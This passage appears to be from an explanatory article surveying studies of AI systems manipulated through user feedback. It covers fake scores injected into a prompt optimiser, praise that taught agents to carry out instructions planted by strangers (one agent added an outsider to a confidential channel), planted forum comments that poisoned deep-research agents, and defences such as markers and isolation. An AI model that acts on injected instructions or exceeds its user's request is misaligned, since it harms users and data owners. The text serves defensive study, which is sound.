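Text can also contain instructions to the model that reads it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this on a prompt optimiser that started with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." In each of 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 answered ten requests, another model scored the answers for helpfulness, and GPT-4.1 used the results to rewrite the instruction. In most of the tests, all the requests were harmful.

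The attacker could write requests but could not change the real scores, so they ended each request with text that looked like the optimiser's own feedback. This text included a fake score, which was 10 for requests likely to produce a harmful answer and 0 for the others. The table shows the highest share of 300 other harmful requests that GPT-4.1 fulfilled after any round. The share started at 7% or 8%.

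| Attack | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 5% |
| Harmful requests and control of the real scores | 54% |
| Harmful requests containing fake scores | 30% |
| Fake scores, with only 10% of requests from the attacker | 18% |
| Fake scores, with tags around each request | 15% |

Harmful requests alone made the system slightly safer, because the optimiser added safety rules in response. But when the real scores measured correctness instead of helpfulness, harmful requests alone raised the share to 27%, and fake scores raised it to 56%. In that case, an attacker who could only write requests did as much damage as one who controlled the real scores.

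The tags in the last row mark where each request begins and ends, so the optimiser can treat a fake score as part of the request. They halved the share of harmful requests fulfilled without making the answers less helpful. But the attacker in this test did not try to bypass the tags, for example by writing a closing tag before the fake score.

### Praise that teaches the wrong lesson

Honest comments can also do harm, because users who praise an action do not always explain what made it right. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that learn from their users. Simulated users asked an agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it. If it did, they replied with praise such as "Great, you correctly completed the task described in the file. Thank you!"

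The researchers then gave the agent new material in which a stranger had inserted a similar task, while the user asked only for a report or summary. Before learning, an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B carried out 4.7% of the inserted tasks. A system called MetaClaw then used 12 conversations to write skills for later use, after which the agent carried out 53.5%. In one case, an agent added an outsider to a confidential channel. One of the stored skills instructed the agent to execute instructions it found in files, without checking whether the user wanted that.

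Screening out dishonest users would not have helped, because the stranger had no influence on the learning. Better examples reduced the problem. With another model, the agent carried out 35.8% of inserted tasks, and 5.8% when the training conversations also included praise for leaving such tasks alone.

### Forum comments that an agent reads but does not learn from

A comment can mislead an AI system without changing it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write a report with sources. Different questions on the same topic often led these agents to the same Reddit threads and other public pages, where anyone could add a comment.

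Researchers at Cornell Tech ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. Their software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the search preview of one popular page per topic, without posting anything online. The agents received the planted text in 57–76% of runs, and 22–37% of all reports mentioned the invented name. The paper's headline figure of 38–51% counts only the runs in which the agent received the text.

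Longer pages gave only partial protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what they read, but 30–53% of reports by agents that received it mentioned the name. In a test with 460 questions about health supplements, 46 reports mentioned a compound that does not exist. The experiments did not test whether moderators would have removed such comments first. However, after an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of supplement forums said people were already trying this.

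Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial services without misleading real users, so they instead counted how often those services cited public pages of this kind. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

Blocking such pages would stop the attack. Blocking them lowered one agent's average quality rating only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the rating does not capture the value of first-hand advice. A filter for unnatural text, like some of those used against fake reviews, would have tended to remove the real comments instead of the planted text, because the planted text was more fluent.

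The agents' models were not trained on these comments. If a moderator deletes a comment, later searches stop finding it once the search engine updates its index, but the deletion does not change a model already trained on that comment.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) shows that an ordinary user can plant false records in an agent's shared memory just by sending it requests. The agent may then use those records when it answers other users.

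### Marking comments as data

Zhao and colleagues' tags mark text as material for the model to examine rather than instructions to follow. Similar markers around outside text removed only about half of the increase that Wang and colleagues measured. Such defences also tend to look better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences, including markers, against attackers who could see the results and revise their text. On one model, the attackers' average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

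Training a model to recognise special markers may work better. In a test of one such method, *LTBD* (2026), forging the markers raised the attack's success rate only from 0.00% to 0.48%.

Markers that label comments as data can stop a model from obeying a fake score or a hidden command. Even perfect markers would not protect a system that learns from comments against false ones, because they do not show whether a comment is true. A comment stating that the lowest average should rank first, for example, is the kind of data such a system is meant to learn from.

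### Reducing comments to fixed answers

A stricter approach is to never show the comment to the model that acts on it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes converting outside text into restricted types of data, which cannot carry instructions. A separate model could read each comment and fill in a few fields, such as whether the answer was correct and whether it was too long.

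The small model in *Learning through Discernment* learns from users' comments with the help of a separate, frozen model, which reads the user's reaction and classifies the work as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear. The small model trains on work in the first two categories. An attacker could still cause a misclassification, but could not insert new wording into the training data.

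Polite comments caused problems even without an attacker. The first version of the reader classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A later version usually interpreted comments correctly, but some users were wrong about whether the agent had succeeded. In a customer service simulation where customers could not see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the examples it learned from were failures for which customers had thanked it.

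Reducing comments to fixed answers also discards much of what makes them useful. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, true scores alone improved results by 0.9 points over training without feedback, while honest comments and scores together improved them by about 4.3 points. A comment reduced to a verdict is in effect a rating, so Sybil accounts can manipulate it like any other.

### Waiting for other users to agree

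An operator could require several users to make the same point before the system learns it, so that one person could not change the system with a single sentence. But a correct comment about a rare problem might never get enough support, and someone with 20 accounts could get around the rule by having a language model word the same demand 20 different ways.

Checking a new comment against what the system has already learned is not a safe substitute. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested a rule that accepted a new record only if it agreed with most of the stored ones. Once most stored records were false, the rule accepted the falsehood and rejected the correction. Truth discovery failed in a similar way in the pothole example.

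A better version would ask a random sample of users whether they agree with a proposed lesson, a check borrowed from Community Notes.

### Keeping one user's lessons from others

The most direct protection is to let a user's comments affect only that user's assistant. This removes most of the motive for manipulation.

Isolation also prevents users from benefiting from each other's experience. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested this with 20 simulated users whose agents navigated websites. When no user had lessons of their own from the website being tested, sharing lessons between users raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. The benefit disappeared when nearly all users had such lessons, so isolation does the least harm when people use an assistant repeatedly for the same kind of work.

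Agents that shared lessons were also more sensitive to poor evidence. When the researchers replaced correct demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, the proportion of correct steps fell by 5.90 points for agents that shared lessons and by 1.53 points for those that didn't. The researchers did not test deliberately false lessons.

Hu and colleagues recommend a compromise in which agents share general procedures but keep personal preferences separate. When agents could see other people's preferences, they sometimes applied them to the wrong user, even though each preference was labelled with its source and the agents were told not to do this. The compromise would keep one user's demand for prices in euros from reaching other users, but a false procedure could still spread. Isolation also does not protect users from their own comments, since the agents that learned to follow strangers'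 instructions did so from their own users' praise.
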